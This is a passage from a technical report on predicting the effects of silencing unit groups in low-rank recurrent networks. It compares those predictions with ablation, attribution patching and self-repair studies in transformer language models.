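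Testing the model's response to a large disturbance before silencing any units can reveal the same weakness. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* pushed models of the simulated zebrafish into a saturated state and observed how they recovered. The unconstrained model decayed at the wrong rate and showed oscillations that the true circuit lacked, while the model with information about the wiring closely followed the true circuit. If a low-rank model fails such a test, the experimenter can add disturbed trials to the fitting data. These can include trials with some groups silenced, as long as the final test uses other groups.

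### Small groups and finite networks

The equation for subpopulations uses averages, and a small group of units can be far from average. Consider again a network of 512 units with a single subpopulation, where $m$ and $n$ each have a variance of 4 and their overlap is 1.5. The table shows how much overlap the network loses when the experimenter silences a random group, and how much this loss typically varies between groups of the same size:

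| Units silenced | Average loss of overlap | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 100% |
| 26 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 54% |
| 51 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 38% |
| 154 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 19% |
| 256 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 13% |

For groups of eight units, the average is almost useless for predicting the effect of silencing a particular group. Silencing some groups would increase the overlap, because their products $mn$ have a negative sum.

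Variation also matters for large groups if the network is close to losing a function. Silencing 154 units leaves an average overlap of 1.05, just enough to sustain a stored choice. But for about 28% of random groups of this size, the overlap would fall below 1 and the network would lose the stored choice. In a network of 4,096 units, silencing the same proportion would cause this loss in only about 5% of cases.

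*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) finds that a reconstruction from very few recorded neurons can differ greatly from the true latent dynamics, even in an idealised case where the experimenter knows the true equations and the values of $m$ and $n$ for every recorded neuron. A small sample of units gives a noisy estimate of the average drive, whether the other units are silent or unrecorded.

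A wide spread of results among random groups of the same size is a sign that predictions based on averages are failing. Running the low-rank model with the chosen units removed avoids these averages, but a model fitted with LINT still has errors in individual entries of $n$. The experimenter can repeat the calculation with several fits and report the range of predictions. If that range includes both normal performance and complete failure, the model cannot predict what silencing the group will do.

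## Comparison with ablating components of language models

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained language models produce their outputs, also remove parts of a network and measure what changes. They usually call this ablation. Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a block of neurons called an MLP. Heads and neurons add their outputs to a shared vector called the residual stream. Later layers take this vector as input, and the model predicts the next word from it. Researchers ablate heads, single neurons, and learned features, which are directions in the model's activity that a separately trained network identifies.

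### What replaces the output

One common test is indirect object identification. After "Anna and Tom came in, and Tom gave the keys to", a model should continue with "Anna". The score is the margin between the two names' logits, the raw values from which the model computes its probabilities. The researcher replaces a component's output, runs the model again and records how far the margin falls. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares the main replacements, and each has a counterpart in a recurrent network:

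| Ablation | Replacement in a language model | Counterpart in a recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Zero silencing |
| Mean | The component's average over many inputs | Clamped silencing |
| Resample | Its output on another, randomly chosen input | Output from a random trial; noise is a rougher version |
| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched input with a different answer | Output from a trial with the signal reversed |
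| Optimal | A constant chosen to do the least damage | Clamping at the constant that preserves most accuracy |

The published silencing tests of low-rank models did not use the counterfactual version, which would produce different errors. In case 2 of the calculations, setting group 1's output to zero leaves choices in context A close to random. If group 1 instead sends the output it had in a trial with signal A reversed, it pushes the latent variable towards the wrong answer, and the network should be wrong on most trials.

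Zero and mean ablation each have a drawback in a transformer. Zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later layers outside their normal range of activity, according to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, a 2024 paper on shrinking models. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of attention heads from another.

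Zero and mean ablation have nearly the same effect in some models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most involved in each of a range of grammatical phenomena. The losses from zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.99 or above in five models, but only at 0.54 in GPT-2. Average activations in the five models were close to zero, so the two replacement values were nearly equal. The study also used one average for all units, so these correlations do not show that clamping each unit at its own average would give the same result as setting it to zero.

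*Successor Heads* (2023) distinguishes a head's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later layers. Similarly, a unit in a recurrent network affects the output directly through the readout and indirectly through the recurrent connections. Unlike a head, which affects only later layers, the unit also affects its own later activity through those connections.

### Measuring first or predicting first

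To explain a behaviour of a language model, researchers usually start by ablating each component in turn and ranking the components by how much damage this does. They then work out what the most important ones do. The result is a circuit, a set of components that together support the behaviour, which they can test, for example by ablating everything outside it. This test can show that the circuit is wrong. However, the researchers measured the damage from each single ablation, whereas the low-rank approach predicts it.

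Ablating first makes sense when there are few components. GPT-2 small, a popular test model, has 144 attention heads, and a computer can ablate them all quickly. But larger models have thousands of neurons in each layer, and researchers may want to average over thousands of prompts. Ablation then takes much more computation, so researchers have estimated its effects without carrying it out.

### Gradient-based estimates

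The most widely used estimate is attribution patching. If $a$ is a component's normal activation, $a'$ its replacement and $M$ the score, the true effect and its estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ is the rate at which the score changes for very small changes in the activation, and the estimate assumes that this rate stays constant up to $a'$. One backward pass computes the gradients for every component.

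*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relation between estimated and measured effects in an early check ($R^2$ = 0.27). *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified two ways that attribution patching misses important components and proposed a correction for each.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the most detailed recent assessment, covering five families of models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five attention heads or other components with the largest true effects, the estimates were off by an average of 7% to 69% of the full range of effects, depending on the model and task. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its measured effect but 27th by its estimated effect, which was too small by a factor of 4.4.

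Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the response of the rest of the network, not to the component itself. They corrected the estimate by adding a second-order term, which measures how the gradient changes along the path from $a$ to $a'$, either in one step or in five smaller ones. The table shows the error for the top five components:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
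|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53% | 51% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 61% | 57% | 57% |

The correction works well for indirect objects in two of the three models but hardly helps with factual recall, where the uncorrected estimates were worst.

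A gradient would fail for a similar reason in a recurrent network. In case 1 of the calculations, the stored value of $\kappa$ is 0.84 in the intact network, and the gradient calculated in that network predicts a fall of 0.016 for every 1% of units silenced. This gives the right value, 0.68, when 10% are silenced. At 30% it gives 0.36 instead of 0.23, and at 40% it gives 0.20, although the network can no longer store a choice. The low-rank calculation avoids this error by updating the gains.

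Carrying out a few of the ablations can also improve the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the error in a component's estimated effect tends to recur across prompts for the same task. They measured some effects exactly on one set of prompts and used the errors to correct the estimated average effects on others. This reduced the error by 75–79% for factual recall in two models, but raised it by 52% for indirect objects in one of them.

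Estimates that are accurate in one model may be inaccurate in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and measured effects in two models that control robots from images and text. In one model, the estimates were almost uncorrelated with the measured effects (r = 0.09).

Estimates can also come from the connections between components. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) scores how strongly each component influences later heads or MLPs, then removes that connection and measures how much worse the model predicts text. In 156 tests on Pythia-6.9B, the rank correlation between the score and this drop in performance within a layer was 0.86 for heads and 0.90 for MLPs. This is the most accurate of these predictions, but it concerns general text prediction, not a particular kind of error. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), a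 second neural network learns to predict which parts of a model's weights can be ablated on each input. This network can make predictions for new inputs, but it does not derive them from a simpler account of how the model works.

These methods are supported by much more evidence than low-rank silencing predictions, whose strictest test covered two groups in one network. But attribution patching estimates the effect of one component at a time on one score. The effect of ablating several components together can differ from the sum of their separate effects, so estimates for individual heads do not provide a prediction for a group.

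### Self-repair

The effects of ablations fail to add up partly because of self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. Researchers first described self-repair in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, where three "name mover" heads promote the correct name. When they ablated these heads, eight backup heads took over much of this role. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between layers of a larger model and named it the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single mechanism.

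*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements for the original example. Ablating the three name movers lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether anyone could have identified the backups beforehand. They judged each score by the probability that it ranks a backup above another head, which is 0.5 by chance. The best score calculated from the intact model reached 0.665. A score based on how much more each remaining head mattered after ablating the name movers reached 0.941. They proved that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant head on any score that describes one component at a time in the intact model.

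Compensation takes several forms. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated them with an exact accounting identity:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the ablated heads' contribution to the margin, and $H$ is how much the margin actually falls. $R$ comes from heads that normally lower the correct name's logit and lower it less after the ablation. $B$ is the net change in all the other heads and MLPs, and $N$ comes from the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the prediction. When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the other components and the normalisation restored 0.97 logits, of which $R$ accounted for 0.32 and $B$ for 0.51.

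To test whether these responses protect the margin, they repeated the ablation while holding the responding heads at their normal output:

| Model | Contribution removed | Loss with normal responses | Loss with backups held | Loss with backups and suppressing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

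In the smallest model, ablation removed 0.80 logits, but the margin did not fall. That result alone would suggest that the heads were unimportant. In the largest model, most of the loss reached the output, even though the backups were still active. At least for this task, the effects of ablation in a small model are therefore a poor guide to its effects in a larger one.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is not a reaction to damage at all. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried over half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal in these neurons by a factor $\lambda$, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The contribution of each later component followed a straight line:

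$$E(\lambda) = o + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ differed reliably from zero for 68 of 81 components and was negative for 52 of those. A component with a negative slope supports the answer more as the signal weakens, but it was already coupled to the signal before the signal weakened.

This can be compatible with the idea of dormant backups. A component with $o = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$ contributes nothing in the intact model, where the two terms cancel, and contributes 1 when the signal is gone. It looks dormant although its coupling never changes. The proof by Gong and colleagues covers scores for single components, whereas $\gamma$ describes the relation between two. However, three of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in the indirect-object circuit did not follow the straight line.

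### Whether a low-rank model would predict compensation

Silencing one subpopulation can affect the others only through the latent variables, which may also change the gains of the other subpopulations. Even with fixed gains, a change in a latent variable can look like self-repair. Suppose two groups each supply a drive of 0.5 to $\kappa$, and a third opposes it with a coupling of −1, so $\kappa$ settles where $\kappa = 1 - \kappa$, at 0.5. Silencing one of the two driving groups removes 0.5, but $\kappa$ falls only to 0.25, because the opposing group now subtracts 0.25 instead of 0.5. Gupta and colleagues would count half of the loss as restored. A low-rank model with fixed gains predicts this, but no group has taken over the lost function, and $\kappa$ has halved.

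Another group can take over only if its gain rises, as the gain of the remaining units does in case 1. A dormant backup would work the same way. Suppose two groups of equal size could both relay signal A, but the second is saturated by a latent variable that the first keeps active. Their couplings are 0.8 and 0.1, a total of 0.9. When the first group is silenced, that latent variable decays, the second group's gain rises, and its coupling could reach 0.8. The total coupling would then fall by 11%, whereas a calculation with fixed gains would predict a fall of 89%. If an outside cue saturates the second group, as in case 2, silencing the first group does not raise the second group's gain, so nothing compensates for the loss.

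A fitted model could still miss the backup if the second group is fully saturated in every trial used for the fit. The group's output is then constant, so the activity gives no information about the covariance between its $n$ loadings and signal A, and fitting the activity cannot separate it from an idle group. An experimenter would have to include trials in which the group is active, or estimate $n$ from the connection weights.

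The recurrent networks in this report have no normalisation step, so they lack the part of self-repair that comes from it. That part seems to be small, since the backups retained about 80% of their increase in importance when Gong and colleagues kept the normalisation fixed.

### What carries over and what remains untested

Grouping units by their connections has a parallel in language models. A transformer neuron reads from the residual stream through one set of weights and writes to it through another, much as units in a low-rank network read through $n$ and write through $m$. Ahmad and colleagues measured how well the output weights of the central neurons aligned with the input weights of later components. In each model, this alignment predicted which components would have the strongest coupling, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. It did not predict whether a component would oppose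 or reinforce the signal, and it does not account for gain.

Low-rank models predict which errors silencing will cause, and similar predictions could be tested in language models. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) scored features of the text that models generated after damage to their weights. Unlike a single logit margin, such scores could test whether damaging one group of components causes a predicted type of mistake.

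Random controls are just as necessary in language models. In the study of grammatical agreement, mean ablation of the selected 1% of units lowered accuracy by 7.9% on average, but ablating random units also lowered it by 5.8%. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in their depth in the model and in how much removing them harmed performance and changed the output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups (a score of 0.40, slightly below chance). Matching random sets by damage as well as by number of units would improve tests of low-rank models, because it would show whether a particular error results from silencing a specific subpopulation or from any equally harmful silencing.

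No published study appears to have predicted the effects of ablation in a transformer by fitting a low-rank recurrent model and sorting its units into subpopulations. The successful low-rank tests used one task and one latent variable, whereas a transformer language model performs a vast number of tasks and its residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A reduced model might still work for a narrow task, since one or two neurons accounted for about half of the true-or-false judgement. The approach is also untested in recurrent networks trained on many tasks, where researchers have grouped units by their activity.

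State-space models such as Mamba are a more natural place to try it, because they are recurrent and compress all the earlier text into a state of fixed size. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) notes that interpretability research has concentrated on transformers. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) applied zero and resample ablation to a Mamba model with 370 million parameters, and both methods identified layers 0 and 39 as important. The usual ablation methods therefore work in such a model, but the experiments did not predict which layers would be important.

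*Motif-Mamba* (2026) comes closest to a low-rank analysis. It adds low-rank recurrent connections between Mamba's channels and studies the resulting latent dynamics. However, its ablations compare separately trained versions of the model, so they show whether the added connections help training but not which channels are necessary in a trained model.

No one seems to have tested the effects of silencing low-rank subpopulations in networks with gated units either. Kuroki and Isomura silenced gated units, but ranked them by weight change. Gates and Mamba's input-dependent transitions let the input control how quickly a unit's activity decays. In the low-rank equation, the input can change a unit's gain, but the time constant $\tau$ is fixed. To predict the effect of silencing a group in these networks, a model would need an equation in which both the gain and the time constant can change.
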